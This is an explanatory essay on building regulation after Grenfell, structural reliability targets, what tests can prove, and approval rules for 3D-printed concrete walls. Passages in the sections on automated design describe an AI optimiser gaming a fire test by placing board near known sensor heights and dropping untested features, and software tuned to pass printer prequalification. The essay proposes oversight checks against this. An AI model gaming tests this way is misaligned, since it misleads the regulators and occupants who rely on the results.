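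The ready-made solution was defective as well. Class 0 described how a surface behaved in small tests, and a thin aluminium skin could protect a polyethylene core well enough to pass them. In 2001 BRE tested a wall of such panels at large scale for the government, and it burned violently. Officials neither published the result nor tightened the guidance, which the Grenfell Tower Inquiry treats as a grave failure. The large test was a much better criterion, but nobody applied it to the wall designed for Grenfell Tower. After the disaster the government tested the same kind of panel with similar foam insulation, and the laboratory stopped the test in under nine minutes because flames had reached the top of the rig.

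Many other buildings had similar walls. In November 2024 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported an official estimate of £16.6 billion for repairing unsafe cladding on English residential buildings over 11 metres tall.

### What England has changed

The government's first major change was a return to a prescriptive rule. In 2018 it banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new high-rise homes, and in 2022 it extended the ban to hotels and hostels. The rule removes the need to interpret a test, but it also excludes some walls that would be safe.

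The Building Safety Act 2022 created the Building Safety Regulator and made it the building control authority for higher-risk buildings. Hayes (2022), in *Building Safety Act (BSA)*, describes these as residential buildings, care homes and hospitals at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Clients, designers and contractors on nearly all building work now have legal duties to make sure that the work complies, and the regulator must approve each higher-risk project before construction starts and again before people move in.

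For other buildings, clients can still choose whether the council or a private company checks the work. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), chaired by Judith Hackitt, concluded that nobody designing a system from scratch would let people choose their own regulator. It found that competition for clients discourages both kinds of checker from inspecting rigorously and taking enforcement action. The panel wants larger public bodies to take over the statutory work. Planning Portal's *Building control at a turning point* (2026) explains that these bodies would allocate each job according to competence, capacity and risk. Clients could state a preference during the transition. According to CIBSE's *Building control reform*, the government has accepted most of the recommendations, but the current system continues until legislation changes it.

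The housing ministry's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (MHCLG, 2026) estimates that regulations cover only about 37% of the British market for construction products. Where no standard exists, the national regulator cannot act against a product even if it has a known problem. The ministry plans a general safety requirement for all products outside the existing standards. According to its consultation (2026), it aims to make the regulations by the end of 2026 and bring them into effect in late 2027. Inside Housing's *Government unveils reforms of construction product regime* reports that every body that assesses products will need a licence from the regulator, and that the government will build public testing capacity alongside the private laboratories.

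The inquiry's first recommendation was a single construction regulator to oversee buildings, products and professions. In its response of 9 July 2026, the government said the new body will grow out of the Building Safety Regulator and will not start work before 2028 (Tresham, 2026). NFRC (2026), a roofing trade body, expects the bill in spring 2027. The inquiry had also proposed that the regulator test and certify products itself, but the government refused because it saw a conflict of interest in one body both regulating and certifying. Manufacturers will therefore go on paying private bodies to assess their products, and much will depend on how strictly the regulator licenses those bodies.

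### Why freedom of means puts the weight on checking

A brick wall resists fire, sheds rain, carries load and lasts for a century. A rule that requires brick secures all of these properties, even if the people who wrote it were thinking only of fire. When a code lets the designer replace brick with a frame, insulation and a thin skin, each property needs its own criterion and someone competent to check it, because any property the code doesn't list depends on the designer's skill and good intentions.

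The failures in New Zealand and England had different causes. New Zealand had no usable criterion for keeping out rain, so officials could not check whether a wall complied. England had a demanding fire test, but manufacturers chose what to submit, paid the laboratory and certifier, and decided which results to publish. Councils that relied on a certificate also depended on how well the certifier had written it.

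Prescriptive rules have these problems too. The Class 0 provision was a ready-made solution, much like a clause in a prescriptive code, and it failed because manufacturers brought out panels that its small tests could not assess. Performance-based regulation does not always fail, either. New Zealand's structural clause, which had detailed criteria, did not produce a comparable crisis. The lesson for regulators is to allow freedom in how a requirement is met only as far as someone independent can verify the result.

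### A program that satisfies the criterion at least cost

Suppose a developer asks an AI system for the cheapest outside wall that passes the English fire test, and the system can simulate the test. Because the sensors are at known heights, a protective board beside a sensor improves the score, while a board anywhere else only adds cost. The system could arrive at much the same arrangement that Celotex used in 2014, without intending to deceive anyone. If the simulation covers only fire, the system will also remove the drainage cavity, the flashings and the eaves, because they add cost without improving the score. The resulting wall could pass in the laboratory but leak and burn on a building.

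A human designer given the same instruction would probably add the flashings anyway, having learned from training and past jobs that walls need them. Competent engineers meet many such requirements without being told to. A code that relies on them to do so works less well when designs depend less on the designer's own judgment. People can also stop meeting these requirements, as the New Zealand developers who cut costs did.

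A word like "adequately" creates a further difficulty because a program cannot calculate with it. The developer's engineer has to replace it with a numerical criterion, and the program then exploits any difference between that criterion and the code's intent. An official who sees only the finished design may not know that the engineer chose the criterion. The building official should therefore approve it before the search begins, much as an American official approves a test method where no recognised one exists.

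Automated design also makes it easier to get approval through repeated attempts. Celotex needed months and a new test wall for its second attempt, whereas a program can produce a thousand variants overnight, and the developer can submit whichever one a particular checker is most likely to accept. Where clients choose their checker, they can also search for the one most likely to approve their design. Tresham reports that the government wants to use AI to help prioritise building applications in England. If applicants can obtain the same software or a good copy of it, they can adjust a design until the software ranks it as low risk.

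An automated designer's work can leave a complete record, which is an advantage over a secretive manufacturer. The inquiry recommended that manufacturers give the regulator the full test history of a certified product, including the failures. Officials could demand the equivalent for a generated design: the instruction, the criteria the program could see, the number of designs it tried and the reasons it rejected the others. They could also hold back a test or analysis, such as a fire starting at a different place on the wall, so that the program could not optimise against it.

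These measures would expose a design fitted to one test, but they would not help the official find a property that nobody had thought to test. Replacing "adequate" with a number, as structural codes do when they set target probabilities of failure, makes cheating on that property harder. The number still has to measure the right thing. Class 0, for example, was a precise rating that a panel filled with polyethylene could earn.

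## Numerical safety targets and what tests can prove

Structural codes set a numerical target for how rarely ordinary variation in loads and strengths should cause a failure. Officials can hold a new structure to this target even when the code has no specific rules for that kind of structure. The target is so demanding that no practical number of tests could show directly that a structure meets it. Engineers rely instead on physical models and experience with similar structures, but they have little such experience when a design is unprecedented.

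### The reliability index

Two beams from the same page of a catalogue break at slightly different loads, and the heaviest crowd that a living room holds in fifty years differs from house to house. The reliability index, written β, compares the gap between average strength and average load with the scatter in both:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average, and the variance is its square. If strength and load vary independently and both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A β of 3 gives a failure probability of one in 740, and a β of 4 gives one in 32,000.

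The living-room beam needed a bending strength of about 95 kN·m. Suppose that beams of the chosen size average 110, with a standard deviation of 8, because the catalogue size is slightly larger than necessary and most steel is stronger than its characteristic value. Suppose also that the largest bending moment in fifty years averages 60, with a standard deviation of 10.5. The difference between the averages is 50 and the combined standard deviation is √(8² + 10.5²), or 13.2, so β is 50/13.2, or 3.8. The probability that the beam fails within the fifty years is about 0.00007, or one in 14,000.

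If a supplier offered a beam of a new material with the same average strength but twice the scatter (a standard deviation of 16), β would fall to 2.6 and the failure probability would rise to one in 220. A customer who compared only average strengths would miss the increased risk.

The failure probability also depends on the shape of the curves. Engineers often describe extreme loads with the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the bell curve. If the load on the original beam follows a Gumbel distribution with the same average and scatter, the failure probability is about one in 500, although the formula still gives a β of 3.8. The two curves differ mainly in loads so rare that a short record is unlikely to contain one. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), known as Eurocode 0, therefore treats β as only a conventional measure of reliability when the distributions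 are not normal. For simplicity, its committee still used bell curves for variable loads, but it noted that extreme-value distributions would be more appropriate.

### What European and American codes aim for

Eurocode 0 contains the rules common to all the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design. It recommends a minimum β for each of three classes of structure, grouped by how bad a failure would be.

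| Consequences of failure | Examples | β over 50 years | Matching failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouses, farm storage | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| High | Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 |

Each target applies to a stated period. For homes and offices, Eurocode 0 also gives a β of 4.7 over one year, which is roughly the same level of safety as its fifty-year target, because a structure has less chance to fail in one year than in fifty. A new generation of Eurocodes is replacing the 2002 set, and CEN's draft *Eurocode Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2020) keeps these targets. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026) is the British edition of the new standard. In the United Kingdom, the older set normally applies until 30 March 2028.

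The main American standard for loads is ASCE 7, from the American Society of Civil Engineers. Its 2022 edition sets a target β of 3.0 for an ordinary building when the part that fails is ductile, meaning that it stretches visibly before it breaks. *Ground Snow Loads for ASCE 7-22* (Maguire, Bean and colleagues, 2022) gives the matching failure probability as 0.00003 a year. Over fifty years that adds up to 0.0015, close to Φ(−3.0) = 0.00135, so the American β must also cover fifty years.

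The gap between Europe's target of 3.8 and America's 3.0 doesn't reliably show that Europe's is much stricter. The two committees made different assumptions, and as the beam example shows, the result of a reliability calculation depends on the scatter and curves assumed.

American targets are higher for failures that would be sudden or widespread. The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2010) reproduces a table from an earlier edition of ASCE 7 in which the target reliability index for an ordinary building is 3.0, rising to 3.5 if the failure is sudden or widespread and 4.0 if it is both. For essential buildings such as hospitals, the target reaches 4.5. The earthquake target is a 1% probability of collapse in fifty years, or about 0.0002 a year, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2022). That is several times the rate allowed in ASCE 7 for the failure of one member under snow or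 wind.

Engineers have to estimate the loads behind these targets from short records. A probability of 0.00003 a year means one failure in about 30,000 years on average, while American snow records cover well under 150 years and often fewer than 50. Maguire and colleagues describe how researchers added four decades of measurements and replaced the old national multiplier, which was based on data from eight locations, with a separate calculation for each site. The design ground snow load for Baltimore, including its multiplier, rose from 40 to 60 pounds per square foot. Baltimore usually gets little lasting snow, but a run of cold storms could leave a great deal. Weather stations had recorded snow loads for decades before this 50% revision, so estimates of the loads on a wholly new type of structure could be even less accurate.

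### What a target of 3.8 leaves out

Neither code's target covers human error, which the failure surveys found to be a cause of most recorded damage. BSI calls the failure probabilities in Eurocode 0 "notional" and says they do not necessarily match actual failure rates. They are meant for comparing structures and keeping the multipliers consistent.

The multipliers mostly come from what Eurocode 0 calls "a long experience of building tradition", and β expresses the resulting level of safety as a number. A β of 3.8 for an office frame therefore partly reflects the frame's resemblance to many successful frames. The same formula can give 3.8 for a branching shell that no one has built before, but no service record supports that value. The 2026 edition also assumes that "appropriately qualified and experienced personnel" design the structure. If an AI system produces the design, the responsible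 engineer has to make that assumption true.

Some ordinary designs also miss the target. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated β for 810 combinations of material, failure type and load that just satisfy the new rules. Under the strictest of three permitted ways of combining loads, β averaged 3.74 but ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. A β of 2.4 means a failure probability of about one in 120 over fifty years, more than a hundred times the target. The researchers add that the absolute values depend on their assumptions, and that no country has reported more failures after twenty years of using the less strict rules.

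The spread matters more than the average for automated design. To even out the results, Köhler and colleagues would raise the multiplier for snow from 1.5 to 2.35 and lower the one for permanent load from 1.35 to 1.19. So a light roof that mainly carries snow has less margin under the current rules than a heavy concrete floor. A program that looks for the lightest roof that passes will remove dead weight, so snow makes up a growing share of the load. The roof still satisfies every formula, but its margin moves towards the low end of the range. For designs produced this way, an official could ask for a calculation of β as well as the usual check with multipliers.

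The targets also apply to single members, such as one beam or one column. If a frame has 100 members, each with an independent one in 14,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about one in 140. Real members share loads and materials, so their failures are partly linked and the true figure is lower. This combined chance matters more for an optimised frame, where few members have strength to spare.

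### How many tests a small probability needs

A laboratory could in principle ignore all this theory and simply test. Suppose that each test ends in failure with probability p, and that the tests are independent. The chance that n tests in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To say with confidence C that the true failure probability is below p, the laboratory needs so many passes that this run of luck would have a probability of only 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives:

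n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of specimens would fail takes 59 tests without a failure. Showing that a design meets a β of 3.8, which is a failure probability of about 0.00007, takes about 41,400. The lower target for a greenhouse would take 6,200 tests, and the higher target for a concert hall would take 351,000. Each test would need a new specimen and a load drawn at random from the possible fifty-year maxima, because the target covers variation in both. Any failure would increase the number of tests needed.

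Software engineers faced the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a common requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. This implies an average of ten billion hours to a failure. One computer would take about 1.1 million years on average to fail once, and 10,000 running at once would take about 114 years to produce one failure.

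Repairing the faults that testing uncovers does not help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run can give confidence in the repaired program. A structure that a program redesigns after a failed test also needs testing again, because the earlier passes were for a different structure.

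Programmers can sometimes avoid the problem by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such a proof could cover the software that calculates a beam's strength, but it could not establish how strong the delivered steel is or how much snow will fall.

Tests can show more about structures than about software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a mechanical part usually fails because some identifiable stress has become too great. A laboratory can therefore load a beam until it breaks and measure its strength, which is far more informative than a pass result. A beam that carries 100 kN can also be trusted to carry 99 kN. Tests show less about very thin or finely balanced structures, in which a small change in shape or load can switch the failure from slow bending to sudden buckling. Optimisation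 tends to produce such structures because it removes the spare material that prevented buckling.

### What five tests can establish

Annex D of Eurocode 0 shows how to get a usable strength from a handful of tests. The first result is the characteristic value, the strength that 95% of specimens should exceed:

characteristic value = mean × (1 − kₙ × V)

Here V is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The factor kₙ is larger when the number of tests, n, is small, because a few specimens may happen to be stronger or more alike than the rest.

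| Tests | kₙ if V is known from earlier tests | kₙ if V comes only from these tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.89 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| Unlimited | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Suppose a laboratory breaks five beams of a new glued-timber type at 92, 96, 98, 104 and 110 kN. The mean is 100 kN and the coefficient of variation, V, is 0.07. Under Annex D, a laboratory with no earlier data cannot assume a V below 0.10, so the characteristic value is 100 × (1 − 2.33 × 0.10), or 77 kN. Unlimited tests with a V of 0.10 would have given 84 kN, so the small sample lowers the value by about 8%.

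To get a strength to design with, the engineer divides the characteristic value by a partial factor, a safety factor applied to strength. For glued timber in bending the factor is 1.25, which gives 61 kN before corrections for moisture and load duration. Eurocode 0 allows the standard factor only if the tests are similar enough to the situations in which engineers normally use it.

An engineer who cannot claim that similarity has to derive the design strength directly from the tests, with a much larger factor in place of kₙ. For five tests the factor is 7.85, and the design strength falls from 61 kN to 21 kN. For four tests it is 11.4, and the calculated strength is negative, so four tests alone do not justify relying on the beam at all. The extra 40 kN in the first figure comes from the history of glued timber. An applicant with a new material has no such history and must run many more tests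 or accept a very heavy beam.

Annex D also has a method for testing a family of parts that differ in size. The engineer writes a formula for strength, measures the dimensions and material of each specimen, and compares the predicted strength with the measured one. Suppose the formula predicts 80, 100 and 120 kN for three joints of different sizes that actually fail at 84, 112 and 126 kN. The best-fitting correction multiplies every prediction by 1.07, and the remaining scatter shows how reliable the corrected formula is. All three tests help calibrate the same formula, even though each size was tested only once. ISO's *Timber structures — Determination of characteristic values* recommends such a model whenever there are fewer than ten tests, because the raw statistics are then unduly conservative.

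If many earlier tests have confirmed a formula, a single new test can be enough. For a V of 0.10, the engineer multiplies the one result by about 0.71, so a joint that breaks at 100 kN has a characteristic strength of 71 kN. This is close to the 77 kN from five tests with no earlier data.

All these methods depend on choosing the right formula. A bending formula can't predict the strength of a joint that splits along the grain, and BSI notes that a member can fail in several fundamentally different ways. Under Annex D, the laboratory should agree a plan beforehand that includes the expected result and failure mode, and run pilot tests if it is unclear which mode governs. If the specimens then fail in an unexpected way, the laboratory has to explain why. This is one of the most useful parts of the procedure for a program's designs, because an engineer who can't predict how a specimen will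 break does not yet understand the design, even if it turns out to be strong.

### Loading the real structure

A proof load is a deliberate overload applied to the actual structure, usually with water or weights. A structure that carries the load is at least that strong, which makes the test especially valuable for one-off structures.

The beam of new material, with an average strength of 110 kN·m and a standard deviation of 16, had a failure probability of one in 220. Suppose the contractor loads the installed beam until the bending moment reaches 95 kN·m. About one such beam in six would fail during the test. If the beam passes, its probability of failing later falls to about one in 38,000.

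The test is informative even if the material's properties are unknown. A beam that has carried 95 kN·m can fail later only under a larger moment, as long as it has not weakened, and in the example a larger moment has a probability of one in 2,300 over fifty years. Raising the proof load to 100 kN·m reduces that probability to one in 14,000, the Eurocode target. One test then establishes for a single beam what would take 41,400 specimens to establish for a whole population. This result assumes that the loads follow a bell curve. With the long-tailed Gumbel curve, the same test shows only that the probability is below about one in 240.

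A proof load on one part can also update the estimate for a larger system. *Probabilistic Assessment of Existing Structures*, a student project, works out this approach both with and without earlier data on strength. Engineers can measure how far a finished floor sags and how quickly it vibrates. If the floor is more flexible than calculated, something in the model or the construction is wrong, even though nothing has broken.

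Proof loading can damage the structure, and it is impractical for an earthquake or a gale on a whole tower. It tests only one arrangement of load, so a branching shell that holds an even layer of snow may still buckle when wind piles the snow on one side. It also tests the structure only in its condition that day. A proof load on opening day would not have revealed the danger to the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River, which collapsed in 1967, killing 46 people, after a crack had grown in one steel link over 40 years through corrosion and repeated stress. US Deadly Events' *1967 — Dec 15, Silver Bridge Collapse* reproduces the official finding, which lists as a contributing cause that nobody knew, when the bridge was designed in 1927, that these kinds of cracking occurred in that type of steel.

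### When a test says something about the next design

Annex D allows its statistical methods only for samples from "identified populations which are sufficiently homogeneous", such as brackets from one production line. The CEN draft likewise limits the results of a reliability calculation to the population that the calculation's probability models describe. Two roofs that an AI system designs for different sites may have no joint, span or shape in common. In that case they share only the program that generated them, so a test of the first roof is evidence about the second only to the extent that it is evidence about the program.

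A regulator can test the program itself. Suppose independent engineers pick 59 of its designs at random, examine each thoroughly and find no serious fault. Using the same formula, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the program's designs have a serious fault. That would help an official decide how closely to check the next design, but 5% is far higher than one in 14,000.

Even the 5% holds only under strict conditions. The sample has to be random and must not be chosen by the vendor. Future projects have to resemble the sampled ones, since Littlewood and Strigini found no way to use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Updating the program creates a new population, so the count starts again.

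Simulating 41,400 designs costs far less than breaking them in a laboratory, so the number of designs becomes much less of an obstacle. But 41,400 passes show only that the program rarely makes mistakes that the simulation can detect. They show even less if the program used the same simulation to search for its designs, because the program discarded every design that failed. The regulator needs physical tests of some randomly chosen designs and a check that the program did not use in its search, ideally one with different software and assumptions.

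Test evidence also carries over between structures that share parts. If a program may use only joints from a tested family, within the tested range of sizes and loads, then the existing tests cover the joints in each new structure, and the corrected strength formulas of Annex D apply to them. Test rules for printed concrete walls similarly tie approval to a particular material and machine. Restricting the joints makes structures somewhat less efficient, because the program can no longer shape every joint to suit its position, but officials then have to assess only how the tested parts will behave together.

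The CEN draft recommends going beyond the standard multipliers in situations outside the usual range. If the uncertainties are unusual, engineers should calculate reliability explicitly. If both the uncertainties and the consequences are exceptional, they should weigh the total risk, including deaths and injuries. If a comparable conventional design exists, they should show that the new design is as reliable, using similar probability models for both. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that someone can construct a probability model for the new structure, and the scatter in that model has to come from tests or from similar structures.

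### Stretching a proven form

A test can miss a danger that appears only at a larger size. Doubling every dimension of a beam makes it eight times as heavy and eight times as resistant to bending, but the weight acts over twice the length, so the stress it causes doubles. A full-size structure may therefore be unable to support itself even if a small model does so easily. AISC (2006) traces this observation to Galileo, who described ships and obelisks that broke up after builders had carefully scaled them up from smaller ones that worked.

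Changes in building method can also create dangers. During the Second World War, American shipyards built Liberty cargo ships with welded hulls, and some broke apart in conditions that riveted ships would have survived. A crack in a riveted hull often stops at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can continue into the next plate. The steel and the shape of the ship were familiar, so tests on plates and comparisons with earlier ships gave little warning.

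The engineer Paul Sibly studied this pattern in bridges for his 1977 thesis, which Henry Petroski quotes in American Scientist as concerned with failures "due to the extrapolation of existing design or construction procedures". Sibly examined several types of large metal bridge that ended in collapse. Before each collapse, engineers had been building longer or more slender spans, trusting their analysis more, or reducing the safety factor, and usually doing more than one of these. There were typically warning signs, but few people paid attention to them.

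Sibly and a supervisor, Alastair Walker, also noticed that the collapses came about thirty years apart. Discover lists them as the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and West Gate in 1970. A popular explanation is that engineers take a generation to forget the caution with which a new form began. In *The 30 year failure cycle*, Brady raises the possibility that the spacing is a coincidence. The evidence for a regular cycle is thin, because the list has only five collapses and omits others such as the Silver Bridge. When a bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told Discover that this might still be within range of the collapse due around 2000, but allowing a seven-year delay makes the cycle hard to disprove.

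The link between stretching a form and collapse is more plausible because the physics supports it. As a form grows longer or thinner, effects that were too small to matter grow at different rates, and eventually one that nobody calculated becomes dominant. Sibly's cases cannot measure how strong the link is, though, because they leave out the many forms that engineers stretched without disaster.

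The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is the clearest example. Its designers had allowed for the sideways push of a much stronger wind than the one of about 65 km/h that destroyed it four months after it opened. They had not allowed for the way a steady wind could make a light, flexible deck twist further and further. The usual calculations omitted this motion because it had seldom been a problem for earlier suspension bridges, which had heavier or stiffer decks. Breaking steel samples or loading the deck with trucks would not have revealed the danger. Only a wind tunnel test of a model that could move as the bridge did would have revealed it.

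The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was about 2.4 metres deep over a main span of 853 metres. An official in 1940 could easily have calculated that it was far shallower in proportion than the decks of earlier long bridges, without understanding the mechanism that would destroy it. An official who receives an AI-generated design could require a list of its spans, slenderness ratios, joint types and working stresses, next to the range that existing structures and tests cover. Anything outside that range would need a physical test at or near full size, under the loads the structure will meet. Petroski (1995), in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, observes that engineers heeded the lessons of past failures least during long periods of rapid technical change. Bridge builders took decades to extend each form until a bridge collapsed, and problems could appear first in the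 many intermediate bridges. An optimisation program can make the same change in one design, so the official may have no intermediate structures to learn from.

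## Approving a machine that builds: 3D-printed concrete walls

Two houses may differ in every dimension but be built with the same concrete printer, mix and layering method. Engineers can test those shared features and apply the results to both houses. The International Code Council's rules for 3D-printed walls work this way. They began in 2019 as acceptance criteria called AC509, and a national standard, ICC 1150, followed in July 2026.

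### From no rule to a national standard

A concrete printer moves a computer-controlled nozzle along a set path and squeezes out soft concrete or mortar in ribbons called beads. The wall rises layer by layer without a mould. *Building code compliance* (Ekenel, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version, Contour Crafting, which dates from 1997 at the University of Southern California. The main saving from printing is that it needs no moulds, which the paper cites as an estimated 40–60% of construction costs.

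The building code had no provisions for printing, so officials could approve a printed wall only as an alternative under Section 104.11. AC509 gave them a common set of tests. It first applied to walls with two printed faces and concrete poured between them. A manufacturer had to test the mix for strength, shrinkage and resistance to freezing, and had to show how the shortest and longest delays between printing layers affected the bond between them. It also had to break full-size walls by pressing them, bending them and pushing them sideways. Engineers divided the average strength by three before using it in design.

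AC509 initially allowed such walls only in one-storey, single-household houses. This limited the harm a failure could cause while evidence was scarce. ICON, a 3D-printing company in Austin, Texas, later announced that ICC-ES had approved the company's printed wall under AC509. ICON also says it led changes to AC509 that allow more kinds of printed wall.

An evaluation report covers one company's product, but in 2023 the International Code Council appointed a committee to write a standard that any builder could use. The Council's *3D Automated Construction Technology for 3D Concrete Walls Consensus Committee* page lists four rounds of public review between 2023 and January 2026. The third draft of the Council's *Standard for Automated Construction Technology for 3D Printing Walls* names the committee's 12 voting members. Four were government regulators and four were users of the standard,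 such as consultants and academics. Nobody represented consumers, insurers or the general public. ICON held the builders' seat, and the founder of Contour Crafting Corporation counted as a user.

The American National Standards Institute approved ICC 1150 on 15 July 2026, according to Building Safety Journal's *Advancing the Future of Construction* (2026). The standard covers load-bearing walls in buildings of one or more storeys, well beyond the small houses that AC509 first allowed. It has legal force only where a city or state adopts it. Elsewhere a builder still needs an alternative-method approval and can offer compliance with the standard as evidence. ISO/ASTM's *Additive Manufacturing for construction* (2023) sets out principles for qualifying printed structures but does not cover design approval, material properties or testing.

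### Why the finished wall is not enough

A wall 2.7 metres high, printed in layers 20 mm thick, has 135 layers and 134 joints. Each joint forms when fresh material lands on material that has begun to stiffen. If the lower layer has dried or hardened too far, the two bond poorly. The mix, the weather and the delay between layers affect the bond. The nozzle matters too, because a bead squeezed out freely has rounded edges and touches the bead below over only part of its width. Under the third draft, engineers should assume contact over 70% of the width, or 90% if the printer shapes both sides of the bead, unless the builder has measurements.

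An inspector looking at the finished wall sees only the outer edges of the beads. Concrete crews routinely fill small moulds from each delivery and crush the hardened samples. This works well for ordinary concrete because the wall, like the sample, is one continuous mass. But a sample moulded at the printer's nozzle has no joints, so it can be strong even if the wall's layers have barely bonded. An official therefore has to know how the machine made the joints.

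The draft's design rules reduce how much depends on them. The required bond strength is only 0.52 newtons per square millimetre, or 3% of the lowest compressive strength allowed. The printed faces carry wind sideways to vertical cores, which are printed shafts that the builder fills with concrete or a similar material around a steel bar. To calculate how well a wall resists sliding along a joint when something pushes it lengthways, engineers count only the steel that crosses the joint:

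sliding resistance = 0.6 × area of steel × stress at which the steel starts to stretch permanently

A bar half an inch thick has an area of 129 mm², and common reinforcing steel starts to stretch permanently at about 414 newtons per square millimetre. One bar provides about 32 kN, which the draft's reduction factors lower to about 20 kN. This figure does not include the bond, so a poor joint does not undermine this part of the design.

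Some builders consider the steel unnecessary. In the International Code Council's *Public Comments Received for Round #2*, Peter Cooperman describes two printed houses in Newport News, Virginia, that a local engineer approved with unfilled walls and only horizontal steel. He argued that the draft would raise costs for such houses, but the committee took no action. With no steel crossing the joints, such a wall resists bending in high wind only through its own weight and the bond between layers. Fabbaloo's *Building Codes and Regulation May Determine the Future Growth* lists many other ways of reinforcing printed concrete, including fibres, mesh and tensioned cables, and notes that regulators have often never seen anything similar.

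### What the printer has to pass

Prequalification under the third draft has a laboratory stage and a field stage. The laboratory tests only the mix, which must, for example, shrink by less than 0.10% after 28 days in air. In the field stage that follows, the producer makes test prints with the mix and printing system it proposes to use on the building.

There are at least two test prints, each with 17 layers and no reinforcement. The printer works at its normal pace except near the middle, where the producer creates the worst joints it expects on a real job:

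- Between layers 8 and 9, and again between layers 10 and 11, the printer pauses for the longest delay that the producer will allow during construction. The crew may not apply glue or prepare the surface in any special way.
- Between layers 9 and 10, it stops for at least eight hours, as it would overnight. The crew then restarts with the producer's own procedure, which may include a bonding agent. The producer must write this procedure down, and it becomes part of the construction documents.

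Technicians sample fresh material from the nozzle at the start, after the long stop and at the end. They wait at least seven days before sawing up the prints.

| Test | Minimum number from two prints | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Crushing moulded samples | 12 made | Strength of the material without joints |
| Crushing sawn cubes | 24 cut | Strength of printed material, with at least one joint in each cube |
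| Bending sawn strips | 12 | Resistance of the joints to opening, with the eight-hour joint in the middle third |
| Pulling on drilled cores | 24 | Force needed to pull the layers apart |

The bending and pulling tests reveal the most about the joints. Crushing cubes along and across the layers shows whether strength depends on direction, but pressing layers together reveals little about how easily they come apart. For the pulling test, a technician drills down through at least three joints, including the eight-hour one, attaches a disc to the top of the core and pulls until something breaks. The laboratory reports the force and how the core failed.

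The producer also saws through the prints and measures how much of each bead's width touches the next. It takes at least 15 measurements and uses a value 2.33 standard deviations below their mean. If the contact width averages 50 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the engineer may assume a contact width of 45.3 mm. If contact widths follow a bell curve, 99% of joints would exceed that value, so it is stricter than an ordinary characteristic value. The 2.33 factor does not allow for the small sample, but the correction would be minor. For 15 measurements, the small-sample formula behind Annex D's factors gives 2.71, which lowers the width to 44.6 mm.

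The test results apply only in weather similar to that during the tests. The producer must run more tests if conditions on the project differ from the average during prequalification by more than 11°C or 20% humidity. Tests at an average of 18°C therefore cover printing between 7 and 29°C. The draft does not specify whether one hot afternoon is enough to require more tests or whether it takes a run of hot days.

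The results go to the responsible engineer, who decides whether they suit the project. The first draft (International Code Council, 2024) also required the producer to state how far it might adjust the mix. ICON asked the committee to exclude proprietary mixes (International Code Council, *ICC Public Comments of 1st Draft of ICC 1150-202X Standard*), and the third draft omits that requirement. The engineer still receives acceptable ranges for the material's flow and air content, but may not learn how far an operator or a program can change the mix to stay within them.

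One objection is that the test prints do not resemble real walls. Hussain Ashoor told the committee that artificial pauses in printing considerably weaken the material, and proposed printing a full-height sample beside the building, but the committee rejected the change. If Ashoor is right about the weakening, the test understates the strength of real walls, which is safe but adds some cost for the producer.

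An error in the other direction is more worrying for an automated system. The producer knows in advance which three joints will have the longest delays, and could slow the nozzle or adjust the mix around them. Software tuned to pass prequalification might do this without anyone intending it. An inspector could make the test harder to anticipate by choosing on the day which layer printing stops at, and could also compare the machine's settings during the test prints with those used in construction.

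### Breaking full-size walls

A builder whose wall does not fit the draft's formulas can test full-size copies instead. An engineer independent of the contractor, manufacturer and supplier must supervise the tests. The builder must test at least six walls in compression, six in bending and three under sideways load, plus each type of connection to the floors and roof. The specimens must represent every reasonable variation in the design, including the shortest and longest delays between layers.

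Under the draft, if every wall in a matching set fails within 15% of the set's average, the engineer may use the average. Otherwise, the engineer must use the lowest result. If three walls fail at 400, 440 and 480 kN, all three are within 15%, or 66 kN, of the 440 kN average, so the engineer can use 440. If they fail at 340, 440 and 540 kN, the average is the same, but the engineer must use 340.

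Three results that happen to be close together therefore receive full credit for their average. The first set has a coefficient of variation of 0.09, which Annex D raises to its minimum of 0.10 when there are no earlier data. The characteristic value would be 440 × (1 − 3.37 × 0.10), or about 292 kN. AC509 as first issued would have divided 440 by three, leaving 147 kN. Instead of a fixed divisor, the draft requires reduction factors and limits the design strength to what the factors for ordinary concrete would give. For a wall that fails by crushing, that factor is 0.65, so the limit is 286 kN, almost twice what AC509 would have allowed from much the same tests.

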